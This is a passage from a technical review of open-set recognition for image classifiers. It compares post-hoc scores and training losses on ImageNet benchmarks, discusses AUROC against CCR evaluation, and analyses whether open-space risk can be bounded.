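If the penalty has worked, unknown inputs have short feature vectors, like the half-length example. MLS, GHOST and COSTARR rank that example well below the typical input. PostMax ranks it slightly above the typical input because it divides by the norm, so it is unsuitable for such a network. An EVM with cosine distances is also unsuitable, as is Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length one. OpenMax with cosine distances remains usable because the logits still depend on the feature vector's length.

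MLS is the natural first choice because it requires no fitting. The main alternative is the product of softmax score and feature norm, which, unlike MLS, depends on components of the feature vector orthogonal to all the class weights. The product will separate known from unknown inputs better if only the known inputs have such components, but MLS is safer if the penalty has failed to shorten these components in unknown inputs. GHOST is worth trying when histograms show that the known classes differ in their typical feature norm. The energy score offers little advantage over MLS when there are many classes and the logits are small.

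This advice is based mostly on the formulas. Bisgin and colleagues combined post-hoc methods with EOS but not with the norm penalty, and PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR were tested on networks trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. For a network trained without a penalty, histograms of feature norms from held-out classes should determine the choice between a score that increases with the norm and one that removes it.

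Every score also needs a threshold. Cruz and colleagues choose it on validation data by maximising what they call open-set accuracy:

p · CCR(θ) + (1 − p) · [1 − FPR(θ)]

where p is the expected share of known inputs in use. With the ten samples from the background section, the best threshold is 0.40 if four-fifths of the inputs are known and 0.90 if only one-fifth are.

The unknown images used in this validation step represent those the system will later receive, and they should be hard to tell from the known classes. When Cruz and colleagues set thresholds using unknown classes that were easy to tell from ImageNet's, then tested on classes similar to ImageNet's, PostMax had a lower open-set accuracy than MSS on Hiera-H (0.634 against 0.673). If a network was trained with negatives, the validation unknowns must also come from classes held out of training, as in cross-class validation. Otherwise,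 the threshold will probably be too low for new unknown classes.

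## Benchmark comparisons with OpenMax and other post-hoc methods

In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of how much builders gain from a new training loss and how much from a better post-hoc method. They trained networks with three losses, applied five post-hoc methods to each network, and repeated this on three selections of ImageNet classes. Whether the loss or the post-hoc method mattered more depended on how closely the unknown images resembled the known classes, and on how many false positives the user could accept.

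### Three selections of ImageNet classes

Palechor and colleagues published the class selections, called protocols, in 2022. Earlier studies on ImageNet either treated all 1,000 challenge classes as known or, like Ryne Roady and colleagues in 2020, divided the classes at random. Neither approach shows how performance changes with the similarity between known and unknown classes. Palechor's group controlled that similarity by choosing whole branches of the WordNet hierarchy.

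| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dogs | 116 breeds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 kinds of food, vehicle and device |
| 2, hunting dogs | 30 hunting breeds | 31 other hunting breeds | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3, mixed | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same groups | 164 classes from the same groups |

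In the dog protocol, unknown inputs are easy to reject because a bagel or a fire engine looks nothing like a dog, but the 116 breeds are hard to tell apart. In the mixed protocol, the known classes are easier to tell apart, but the unknown classes include other dog breeds, birds and insects. Each class has 50 test images.

Bisgin and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on each protocol for 120 epochs: one with plain softmax cross-entropy, one with a background class and one with EOS. They scored every network with MSS, MLS, OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) and PROSER, and reported results separately for new images of the negative classes and for images of unknown classes.

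They did not test the Objectosphere loss, so their only evidence on norm-based training comes from EOS, which has no explicit norm penalty. They used a single architecture and did not report the variation between training runs. They tuned OpenMax, EVM and PROSER on validation images of known and negative classes to maximise the sum of the CCRs at four FPRs. Even a network trained without negatives therefore benefited from them a little, and settings that work for negatives may work less well for unknowns.

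### Distant unknowns

The table gives the CCR on the dog protocol for six of the 15 combinations.

| Loss | Score | Unknowns, FPR 0.001 | Unknowns, FPR 0.01 | Unknowns, FPR 0.1 | Negatives, FPR 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MSS | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Softmax | MLS | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Softmax | OpenMax | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| EOS | MSS | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
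| EOS | MLS | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EOS | OpenMax | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

At an FPR of 0.01, changing the score improved the CCR more than changing the loss did. OpenMax raised the CCR of the softmax network from 0.32 to 0.55, while EOS training with the original score raised it only to 0.41. Combining the two gave 0.59, so EOS added about 0.03 to OpenMax alone. At an FPR of 0.1, however, EOS with MSS reached a CCR of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for softmax with OpenMax. No method could do much better than 0.67, because the networks classify only about 68% of the dogs correctly even when they reject nothing.

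MLS needs no fitting, and on the softmax network it came within 0.05 of OpenMax at an FPR of 0.01 and beat it at an FPR of 0.1. At an FPR of 0.01, MLS did no better on the EOS network than on the softmax network. Someone who expects only distant unknowns and has no negatives can therefore get most of the benefit by thresholding the largest logit of an ordinary network.

Bisgin and colleagues attribute OpenMax's success to its use of distances within each class, which makes its fit independent of what the unknown images look like. EVM, which relies on the spacing between classes, did worse than MSS with all three losses at an FPR of 0.01. PROSER worked best after EOS training, reaching a CCR of 0.69 at an FPR of 0.1, the highest of all combinations. They attribute this to EOS gathering the negatives near the centre of feature space, which gives PROSER's fine-tuning a better starting point.

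On new images of the negative classes, the loss mattered far more than the score. EOS with MSS reached 0.60 at an FPR of 0.01, against 0.31 for softmax with OpenMax. This result is relevant to some real systems, whose irrelevant inputs are mostly predictable. For example, a camera that counts deer will photograph many cows and dogs, and its builder can collect pictures of both. Bisgin and colleagues recommend EOS with such images as negatives when the builder knows what the system has to ignore.

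### Similar unknowns

On the mixed protocol, these large differences almost disappear. The table gives the CCR at an FPR of 0.1.

| Loss | Score | Unknowns | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MSS | 0.540 | 0.433 |
| Softmax | OpenMax | 0.546 | 0.432 |
| EOS | MSS | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| EOS | OpenMax | 0.574 | 0.624 |

With MSS, EOS raised the CCR by 0.22 on the negatives but only by 0.03 on the unknowns. The negative and unknown classes come from the same groups, so their distance from the known classes cannot explain the difference. The EOS network had mainly learned to reject the 97 classes it trained on, which helped little in rejecting other birds, dogs or vehicles. OpenMax raised the CCR by less than 0.01 with either loss, and MLS lowered the CCR of the softmax network to 0.519.

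EOS seems to have a clearer advantage at an FPR of 0.01, where it reached a CCR of 0.29 with either MSS or OpenMax. The softmax network reached 0.21 with MLS but has no result with MSS or OpenMax, because those scores saturated at 1 for more than 1% of the unknown images.

Part of this failure comes from how the computer stores the score. Scores of 0.999999999 and 0.9999999999 can both round to 1, although the logits behind them differ. The following quantity ranks inputs exactly as MSS does, because it rises whenever the largest probability S_m rises, and it does not saturate:

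log[S_m / (1 − S_m)] = l_m − log(sum of exp(l_c) over all classes c other than m)

Applying the same formula to OpenMax's revised logits would also restore its missing results. These might still be worse than EOS's, but a comparison should not count rounding as a weakness of the training loss.

### The weight of negatives and the choice of epoch

Bisgin and colleagues' table does not quite support their conclusion that EOS was better than the background class throughout. On the hunting-dog protocol at an FPR of 0.001, for example, a background class with EVM had the highest CCR on unknowns. The two methods also received very different amounts of training on negatives.

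In background-class training, each image is weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its class, so every class has the same total weight. On the dog protocol, the background class therefore accounts for 1/117 of the total, or less than 1%. In EOS training, every image has the same weight, and the 69,680 negatives make up 37% of the training set.

Palechor and colleagues suspected that their balancing was too drastic and that larger weights for negatives might help the background class, so it is less surprising that van den Bergh and colleagues found in 2026 that the background class outperformed the length-based losses. EOS was about two percentage points less accurate than softmax on known classes in the hunting-dog protocol and one point less accurate in the mixed protocol, which Bisgin and colleagues attribute to the large weight of the negatives.

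The number of training epochs had an even larger effect. In the 2022 paper, Palechor and colleagues proposed a confidence measure for choosing the best epoch on validation data:

γ = ½ · (γ⁺ + γ⁻)

γ⁺ is the average softmax score of the correct class on known images. For softmax and EOS, γ⁻ is the average of 1 − S_m + 1/K on negatives, where S_m is the largest score and K is the number of classes, so γ⁻ equals 1 if the network gives every class the same probability. The table compares the final epoch with the epoch selected using γ, on the dog protocol with MSS.

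| Loss | Epoch | CCR at an FPR of 0.01 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 120 | 0.326 | 0.678 |
| Softmax | 20 | 0.543 | 0.667 |
| Background class | 120 | 0.342 | 0.663 |
| Background class | 99 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| EOS | 120 | 0.409 | 0.684 |
| EOS | 105 | 0.535 | 0.694 |

Stopping the softmax network at epoch 20 raised its CCR by about as much as OpenMax did, and the advantage of EOS over softmax disappeared. The average top score on unknown images, calculated from γ⁻, was about 0.10 at epoch 20 and 0.54 at epoch 120. The next 100 epochs therefore made the network much more confident on these images of food and vehicles, but raised its accuracy on dogs by only one percentage point. This fits the earlier finding that cross-entropy keeps lengthening feature vectors after the network has learned to classify its training images.

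Early stopping is not a general substitute for a better loss or score. It lowered the softmax network's CCR at an FPR of 0.01 from 0.189 to 0.134 on the hunting-dog protocol, and lowered accuracy by three percentage points on the mixed protocol. Palechor and colleagues therefore recommend their measure only for losses that use negatives. The measure also needs negatives for validation, so the softmax network that was stopped at epoch 20 made some use of them.

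The two EOS rows are fifteen epochs apart and differ in CCR by 0.13, more than the 0.08 gap between EOS and softmax at the final epoch. Bisgin and colleagues used the last epoch for every network because they knew of no validation measure that suits all three losses. This choice is defensible, but it leaves the smaller differences in their tables uncertain, including the 0.03 that EOS added to OpenMax.

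### Why AUROC and OSCR curves rank methods differently

On the dog protocol, EOS with MSS had a higher AUROC than softmax with OpenMax (0.966 versus 0.920) but a lower CCR at an FPR of 0.01 (0.41 versus 0.55). MLS had the highest AUROC on every protocol, for both negatives and unknowns, but other scores often had a higher CCR at a given FPR. Bisgin and colleagues included AUROC only to show that it can lead to wrong conclusions in cases like these.

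The AUROC doesn't depend on which label an accepted image gets. It also averages over all FPRs from 0 to 1, whereas a working system uses one threshold. The averaging seems to matter more in this example, because the two systems have almost the same accuracy (0.684 and 0.690). Accepting no known images at FPRs below 0.01 would lower a system's AUROC by at most 0.01, so even a large difference between systems in that range barely affects the total. At an FPR of 0.1, EOS with MSS also has the higher CCR, which agrees with the AUROC. At an FPR of 0.01, an ordinary ROC curve would probably show the same reversal as the OSCR curve.

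Ignoring the labels can still hide important differences. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 100 known images, and the threshold rejects 20. The CCR is 0.8 if the rejected images are the mislabelled ones, but 0.6 if they were all labelled correctly. Accuracy and the share of known images accepted are both 0.8 in either case. Accuracy and AUROC, which many OOD papers report together, therefore cannot distinguish these two systems.

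OOD researchers have reasons for keeping the AUROC. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat detection as a binary decision between known and unknown, for which the AUROC is an established measure. They consider the best threshold to depend on the case, and the AUROC doesn't need one. Random guessing also always scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that other measures correlated strongly with the AUROC in their tests. The AUROC also uses every image in the test set, whereas the CCR at an FPR of 0.001 on the dog protocol depends on a threshold set by about eight of 8,300 unknown images.

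Wang and colleagues nevertheless agree that the AUROC does not measure whether a system labels images reliably. They proposed outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an accepted image as correct if its label is right, and a rejected image as correct if it comes from the shifted data and the classifier would have mislabelled it. On networks trained with cross-entropy, this accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.661 for MSS, 0.658 for MLS and 0.655 for the energy score. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.781, 0.793 and 0.794, so including the labels reversed the ranking, although the differences are small.

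Open-set papers also use the macro-F1 score, which balances missed images against false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. Palechor and colleagues object that it involves a separate threshold for each class, so one image can belong to several classes and also count as unknown. Researchers often choose these thresholds on the test set and report only the best result. The score also requires an explicit probability for "unknown", which softmax and EOS networks do not produce.

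The CCR at an FPR acceptable for the application is the most direct guide to choosing a detector. The AUROC is more useful when that rate is not yet known or the test set is too small to measure it. Readers also have to check what "positive" means in each paper. Zhang and colleagues call unknown images positive, so their FPR at a 95% true positive rate is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the system detects 95% of the unknown ones. In papers that call known images positive, this FPR is the share of unknown images accepted. Swapping the two groups leaves the AUROC unchanged.

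### Rankings in OpenOOD

Many papers on OOD detection use the OpenOOD benchmark. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), included only small open-set tests, such as training on six of the ten MNIST digits and testing on the other four. That version's training outliers also shared some classes with the test data, which Zhang and colleagues say turned detection into a trivial supervised task. In version 1.5 (June 2023), they removed the overlap, added separate outliers for validation, and extended the tests to ImageNet. The same month, they opened a public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which covers more than 35 methods and their combinations.

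The results published in 2023 include neither EOS nor Objectosphere. The closest method they include is outlier exposure (OE), whose loss is nearly the same as EOS. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18, except on the full ImageNet, where the network is a ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
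| MSS | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| MLS | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.902 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| OE | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.890 | not tested | not tested |

OpenMax did worse than MSS on near data in all four cases, but clearly better on far data for the full ImageNet. This agrees with its results on the dog and mixed protocols, although the measure, the networks and the unknown images all differ. OpenMax seems to be better suited to distant unknowns.

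OE had the highest AUROC of these methods on near data, but its lead over MSS shrank from 0.068 on CIFAR-10 to 0.015 on ImageNet-200. The outliers for ImageNet-200 were the other 800 ImageNet classes, which are about as close to the known classes as real negatives can be. On far data OE did slightly worse than MSS. The large gain on CIFAR-100 also needs some caution, because in Abrahao's tests with the same outliers, OE helped on TinyImageNet, which shares its source with those outliers, but not on CIFAR-10, the other near dataset.

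Zhang and colleagues did not test OE on the full ImageNet because they struggled to find training outliers whose classes did not overlap with the test data. They add that no method of this kind had yet succeeded at that scale. Anyone building a classifier with many known classes faces the same difficulty, because fewer similar images remain to serve as negatives.

Ordinary data augmentation produced gains of a similar size without training on outliers. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of training images, raised the near AUROC of MSS from 0.833 to 0.841, about half of the gain from OE. On the full ImageNet, AugMix raised it from 0.760 to 0.775. A fair test of a new loss should therefore use an equally good training recipe for the baseline.

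No method performed best on every dataset. ReAct and ASH, which modify a trained network's activations before scoring, were among the best on ImageNet but less competitive on CIFAR. The nearest-neighbour score and rotation prediction did well on CIFAR but had no clear advantage on ImageNet. Rankings on small images, such as those in CIFAR, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for large ones.

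### Outlier exposure with more classes and finer distinctions

Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that OE nearly solves the usual small tests but struggles on large ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, OE raised the average AUROC of MSS over six other datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. When they divided the classes of TinyImageNet into known and unknown, OE lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.798 to 0.787.

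Their large-scale tests used a ResNet-50 with MLS. The outliers came from either Places, a set of scene photographs, or YFCC15M, a large collection of web photographs. The table gives the AUROC for unknown classes. The "hard" unknown classes in each dataset are those that most resemble the known ones.

| Known and unknown classes | Cross-entropy | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
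| ImageNet, easy | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet, hard | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| Birds, hard | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Cars, hard | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft, hard | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |

On ImageNet, OE with scene photographs was slightly better than cross-entropy, but it did worse when the network had to distinguish bird species or car models, where photographs of streets and kitchens look very different from the training images. OE with YFCC15M images did worse than cross-entropy in every row, possibly because web photographs include many birds, cars and aircraft. Training on them as outliers would teach the network to assign low confidence to objects it should recognise.

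The paper's averages slightly exaggerate the problem. The reported averages are 0.827 for cross-entropy, 0.789 for OE with Places and 0.715 for OE with YFCC15M, but the individual OE results average 0.791 with Places and 0.740 with YFCC15M. These averages also include covariate-shift tests, which have no new classes.

To explain the results, Wang and colleagues measured the distance in feature space between the test images and the training outliers. Detection got worse as this distance grew. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the nearest neighbours of the unknown images often came from the 300,000 random images used as outliers, but this was not consistently true in the large tests. The link between distance and detection is a correlation across datasets, but it agrees with the 2018 digit experiment and Abrahao's comparison of near and distant outliers.

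### Do length-sensitive scores still help on large datasets?

Wang and colleagues also recommend scores that are sensitive to feature magnitude, such as MLS and the energy score, for both small and large datasets. For new classes, their results support this only on small datasets. MLS raised the average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.903 on the four small open-set tests, but the average for new classes of ImageNet and of birds was 0.807 with both MSS and MLS. MLS did better overall in the large tests because it raised the average under covariate shift from 0.755 to 0.779.

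The better AUROC of MLS on these covariate-shift tests is an advantage only if users want the system to flag drawings of known objects or blurred photographs of them. Flagging such images is correct in these tests, but it is an error in the "full-spectrum" tests of Zhang and colleagues, where the same kinds of image count as known.

The training recipe can also make a length-sensitive score less effective. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, lowered the average AUROC on the six other datasets from 0.944 to 0.866 with MLS and from 0.934 to 0.878 with MSS. They suggest that sharing confidence between two classes reduces the largest magnitudes. On the open-set tests, however, Mixup made almost no difference with either score.

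Post-hoc methods that suit an ordinary network can harm one trained with outliers. Adding ReAct, which caps large activations, to MLS lowered the average AUROC on the six datasets from 0.944 to 0.933 after plain training, and from 0.986 to 0.869 after OE. EVM had a similar problem after EOS training on the dog protocol. Capping may remove the strong activations that the outlier-trained network uses to separate known images from unknown ones, although the paper does not test this.

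In these comparisons, all the networks trained with negatives or outliers were ResNets. The 2025 tests of GHOST and COSTARR, and Müller and Hein's 2025 survey of 44 ImageNet models, included large pretrained transformers but compared only post-hoc scores on them. The published results therefore do not show whether fine-tuning a transformer with EOS or Objectosphere would beat using a good post-hoc score on the original network. A builder can test this by fine-tuning one network with cross-entropy and another with EOS, then scoring both with MSS, MLS and OpenMax. The unknown images should come from classes held out of both training and tuning, and both networks need the same augmentation and the same rule for choosing the epoch.

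## Whether open-space risk can be bounded

Every comparison in the previous section depends on which unknown images the experimenters chose. A detector that rejects food and vehicles may still accept other unknown images that nobody tested. Open-set researchers have therefore looked for a guarantee that needs no unknown images. This is usually a limit on open-space risk, the share of the accepted region that lies far from all training samples. A norm penalty does not limit this risk. It can be limited with a maximum norm or a distance test, but these offer little protection against inputs that resemble the known classes.

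### Open space as a share of volume

In 2013, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalised open set recognition as a constrained minimisation problem. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, adapt their definition of risk. They draw a ball of radius r around every training sample and a much larger ball S_o around all of them. Open space O is the part of S_o outside the small balls. If f(x) is positive where the system accepts x as a given class and zero elsewhere, its open-space risk is

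R_O(f) = (integral of f over O) / (integral of f over S_o)

If f is 1 wherever the system accepts, this ratio is the fraction of the accepted volume that lies in open space. The system should minimise the sum of this ratio and a constant times the error on known data. Without the error term, it could reach zero risk by accepting only a tiny region around one training sample.

Suppose a class has training samples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, r is 0.5, and S_o runs from −10 to 10. The small balls cover the interval from 0.5 to 3.5. A rule that accepts everything above 0.5 accepts a length of 9.5, of which 6.5 is open space, so its risk is 0.68. If S_o runs from −100 to 100, the same rule has a risk of 0.97. A rule that accepts only the interval from 0 to 4 has a risk of 0.25 in both cases.

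The data do not determine r or the size of S_o. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) describes the theory's main challenge as defining open space and making the risk computable.

Papers also differ on where open space ends. In Bendale and Boult's version, it stops at the edge of S_o, so the ratio never exceeds 1 and every classifier has bounded risk. In that version, a bound is useful only if it is close to zero. *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (Rozsa and Boult, 2019) lets open space extend without limit and uses S_o only in the denominator, so a rule that accepts an unbounded region can have infinite risk. A claim of "bounded risk" may therefore mean a small ratio, a finite accepted volume, or only the limit of 1 that every classifier meets in Bendale and Boult's version.

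The first algorithm built on this theory, the 1-vs-set machine, replaces the half-space that a linear classifier accepts with a slab between two parallel planes. In two dimensions, if this slab is a strip 2 wide, S_o has a radius of 100 and the training balls cover an area of 20, the risk is about 0.95 for the strip and 0.999 for a half-plane. The strip accepts about one-fortieth of the area that the half-plane does, but it is infinitely long, so its risk still approaches 1 as S_o grows.

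### Probabilities that fade with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), introduced a condition that rules out endless regions. In a compact abating probability (CAP) model, the probability of belonging to a class falls as a point moves from known data into open space. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, state the "abating" part as a bound. For every point h there must be a training sample h* such that

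0 < A(h) ≤ Ψ(distance from h to h*)

where A is the score and Ψ is a continuous, decreasing function with a finite integral of its square. The "compact" part sets the probability to zero beyond a cut-off. For example, a score of exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the nearest training sample, stays above 0.1 only up to d = 2.15. If the system rejects scores below 0.1 and r is at least 2.15, it accepts no open space.

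Bendale and Boult prove that a weighted sum of several CAP models can also have zero open-space risk, provided no weight is negative. Each model accepts a bounded region, the sum is positive only where at least one model is, and a finite union of bounded regions is bounded. They warn that their theorems do not cover every algorithm with a rejection threshold, and that thresholding the outputs of a convolutional network, for instance, does not manage open-space risk. They also concede that a system may barely generalise beyond its training samples at the threshold that gives zero risk.

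Their other theorem extends the result to linearly transformed features, including projections onto fewer dimensions. This case matters because the final layer of a classifier is such a projection, often from hundreds of features to ten logits. The theorem treats the image of the original open space as the open space of the projected features. But if a projection keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, a training sample at (0, 0) and a distant point at (0, 1000) both land on 0, so 0 belongs to the projected open space. A classifier that avoided that space would reject the training sample too.

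If one instead redefines open space around the projected training samples, a classifier can have zero risk after the projection and still accept (0, 1000). Under either definition, the theorem does not turn a useful bound on the logits into a useful bound on the features. Bendale and Boult note that any risk above zero can grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

### The OpenMax theorem

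Bendale and Boult use these results to argue that OpenMax, which lowers logits according to each input's distance from the class means, is a true open-set method. In their proof, the Weibull outlier probability rises with distance, so its complement falls with distance and can serve as a CAP model. They argue that OpenMax applies a weighted monotonic transformation to these probabilities, and conclude from the earlier theorems that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" manages open-space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors.

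The middle step fails in some cases, because OpenMax multiplies the outlier probabilities by logits, and logits can be negative. For example, with ten classes and α = 10, an input can be so far from every class mean that all outlier probabilities are 1. If its top logit is 100 and the others are −30, the revised top logit is 10 and the next highest is −6. The unknown class's logit is the sum of 90 from the top class and −108 from the rest, which is −18. OpenMax therefore accepts the input with a probability of nearly 1, and multiplying all the logits by ten makes it more confident. The accepted region is therefore unbounded, even with Euclidean distances.

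A small α causes the same problem without negative logits. With α = 2, OpenMax halves the top logit of an extremely distant input and leaves the runner-up unchanged. If the logits are 100, 90 and eight zeros, the top two become 50 and 90 and the unknown class gets 50, so OpenMax accepts the input as the second class. This setting is plausible, since the best values of α Bisgin and colleagues found ranged from 2 to 10.

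With α = 10 and no negative logits, the theorem's conclusion does hold for Euclidean distances. Once all the distances are extreme, the unknown logit exceeds every revised logit, and the difference grows with the length of the activation vector.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the activation vectors, which in the original method are the logits. A feature vector can change by any amount in a direction orthogonal to all the class weights without changing the logits, so a bounded region of logits corresponds to an unbounded region of features. Very different images can also share an activation vector. Bendale and Boult argue that a fooling image for an ImageNet network would also have to match the target class's typical scores for the other 999 classes. This makes fooling images harder to construct, but it doesn't prove that an image with matching scores would look like the class.

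The VAST implementation replaces the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which removes the guarantee because the cosine distance ignores length and so lacks the compact abating property. In the earlier example of a typical image, the revised logits were 5, 0.4 and 0.3, with 2.3 for the unknown class. If the feature vector becomes ten times longer and the final layer has no biases, the cosine distances stay the same and the revised logits become 50, 4 and 3, with 23 for the unknown class. The probability of the first class rises from 0.92 to almost 1.

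### Why accepted vectors come with endless rays

The same thing happens in any softmax classifier without biases. Lengthening a feature vector multiplies all its logits by the same factor, which never lowers the top softmax score. If a detector that thresholds this score accepts a feature vector, it also accepts every longer vector in the same direction, so the region it accepts is unbounded.

If the score is strictly above the threshold, the detector also accepts slightly different directions, so the accepted region includes a cone around the ray. The volume of this cone inside a ball of radius R grows in proportion to R^d, where d is the number of features, while the small balls around the training samples keep a fixed volume. The open-space risk therefore approaches 1 as R grows. Biases don't prevent this, because they add a constant to the logits while the other terms grow with the vector's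 length. If one class's logit grows fastest along the ray, that class's probability approaches 1 whatever the biases are.

Changing the score often fails to bound open-space risk. Without biases, as a feature vector grows in a fixed direction, a positive top logit rises, the product of softmax score and feature norm also rises, PostMax stays constant, and COSTARR levels off.

By contrast, GHOST can bound the region it accepts. As a vector lengthens, its score approaches a limit that depends only on its direction, so a threshold above the largest such limit rejects every sufficiently long vector. In the two-class example from the section on scoring, the limit for the first class is at most 1.6 and the typical input scored 10.5, so any threshold between those values gives that class a bounded accepted region.

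### How much of the space a minimum norm rejects

A norm penalty adds a useful test at the other end of the ray. Suppose training has worked perfectly and the detector rejects every feature vector shorter than a minimum norm τ (a length here, not LogitNorm's temperature). The rejected vectors form a ball around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so within a larger ball of radius R, the rejected fraction is

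(τ/R)^d

| Features (d) | R = 1.01τ | R = 1.1τ | R = 2τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 512 | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ |

With two features, as in the network that Dhamija and colleagues used for plotting, a minimum-norm threshold rejects a quarter of the area of a disc with twice the threshold radius. With 512 features, it rejects only about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of the volume of a ball with twice the threshold radius. Even if the ball's radius is only 1% larger than the threshold, more than 99% of its volume is outside the rejected region. These fractions are the same if a ReLU makes all features non-negative, because it reduces both volumes in the same proportion. Two-dimensional plots of feature space therefore make a norm threshold appear to exclude a much larger share of the space than it does with 512 features.

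The theorems of Dhamija and colleagues do not bound open-space risk. They locate the minimum of the loss for training negatives, but they do not show that an unseen input will land near it, and they do not limit the length of a feature vector.

### Adding an upper limit or a distance test

Adding a maximum norm bounds the accepted region. If the detector accepts only feature vectors with norms between τ and an upper limit U, that region lies inside a ball of radius U. A builder could set U for each class at the 99.9th percentile of feature norms on held-out known images. This would lower the correct classification rate on similar images by at most about 0.001, and by less if some of the rejected images would not have been classified correctly anyway.

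The extra test can also matter for ordinary photographs. In the transformer that Cruz and colleagues examined, unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones, so a minimum norm would have favoured the unknown images. A maximum norm could have rejected many of them. One can check a detector for the ray problem by multiplying the feature vectors of some known validation images by ten and scoring them again. If the detector accepts them all, it has no effective upper limit on vector length.

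A bounded open space can still be very large. Suppose a network has 512 features and 50,000 training samples, and r is a tenth of U. The balls of radius r around the samples fill at most 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰⁸ of the ball of radius U, while the shell between U/2 and U fills all but about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of that ball. Unless the score threshold shrinks the shell by an enormous factor, nearly all of the region the detector accepts is open space.

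A distance test can reduce open-space risk to zero by accepting a feature vector only when it lies within r of a training sample, because open space is defined as everything farther away. The nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 does this if it uses unscaled feature vectors and a threshold of r. The Mahalanobis distance also gives a bounded region, provided the estimated spread is finite in every direction. Mahalanobis++ doesn't, because it first scales every vector to length one.

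However, raising the distance threshold from r to 1.1r multiplies the volume of each ball by 1.1⁵¹², or about 10²¹. If the balls do not overlap, the open-space risk jumps from zero to practically 1, even though the change may hardly affect which images the system accepts. With hundreds of features, the open-space risk therefore mostly shows whether the threshold is above or below the chosen r.

### When all features are bounded anyway

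Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, argue that deep networks make the requirement of bounded risk redundant. Their theorem assumes that the inputs come from a bounded range, as pixel values do, and that the network combines finitely many bounded activation functions. Every feature then has a lower and an upper limit. They build an open-set classifier that keeps the original prediction if all features lie within these limits and outputs "unknown" otherwise.

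The theorem assumes bounded activations, which excludes ReLU because it has no upper limit, but this assumption is unnecessary. A ReLU network with finite weights is continuous, so it also maps a bounded range of inputs to a bounded set of features.

The theorem shows that the accepted volume is finite, but not that the new classifier rejects anything. No feature vector from the network can exceed the limits L and U, so the new classifier never answers "unknown" and gives every image the same label as before. By the theorem's standard, a digit classifier that labels every Devanagari character as a digit has bounded open-space risk.

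Jafarzadeh and colleagues use the theorem mainly to drop the formal requirement from their definitions. They also argue that, in practice, overlap between known and unknown features may be at least as serious a problem as distant features. This practical argument is a better reason than the theorem to give less attention to distant regions, and the earlier results on similar unknown classes support it.

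### Activations shaped like a tent

Rozsa and Boult try to limit open-space risk inside the network. They treat each activation function as a weak classifier that recognises a feature when its output is positive. A ReLU's output grows with its input, so it responds most strongly to inputs far beyond any seen in training. They prove that monotonic activations, including the sigmoid, have unbounded open-space risk, because the area under the curve to the right of the training data is infinite.

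This seems to contradict Jafarzadeh and colleagues' proof that a sigmoid guarantees bounded risk because the two proofs measure different things. A sigmoid's output never exceeds 1, so the set of possible outputs is bounded, but the set of inputs that produce an output near 1 is unbounded.

The proposed replacement responds only within a limited range:

f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|)

Training adjusts δ, which is both the height of the tent and its half-width. With δ = 1, an input of 0.3 gives an output of 0.7 and an input of 5 gives zero, whereas a ReLU would output 5. The area under the tent is δ², so the risk is bounded. Rozsa and Boult concede that the risk of any activation is bounded in practice, since real networks have finite weights and inputs, but they expect tents to make the risk much smaller.

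Bounding the region where each unit is active does not bound the network's response. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of many pixels, and its tent activation is nonzero wherever that sum is near zero. With more than one pixel, this region is an unbounded slab. For any input far enough away to lie outside all the slabs, every unit in the layer outputs zero, so the later layers receive the same values. If they turn those values into a confident prediction, the network will be equally confident about all such inputs. Training would still have to make the network reject these inputs, for example by giving them a short feature vector.

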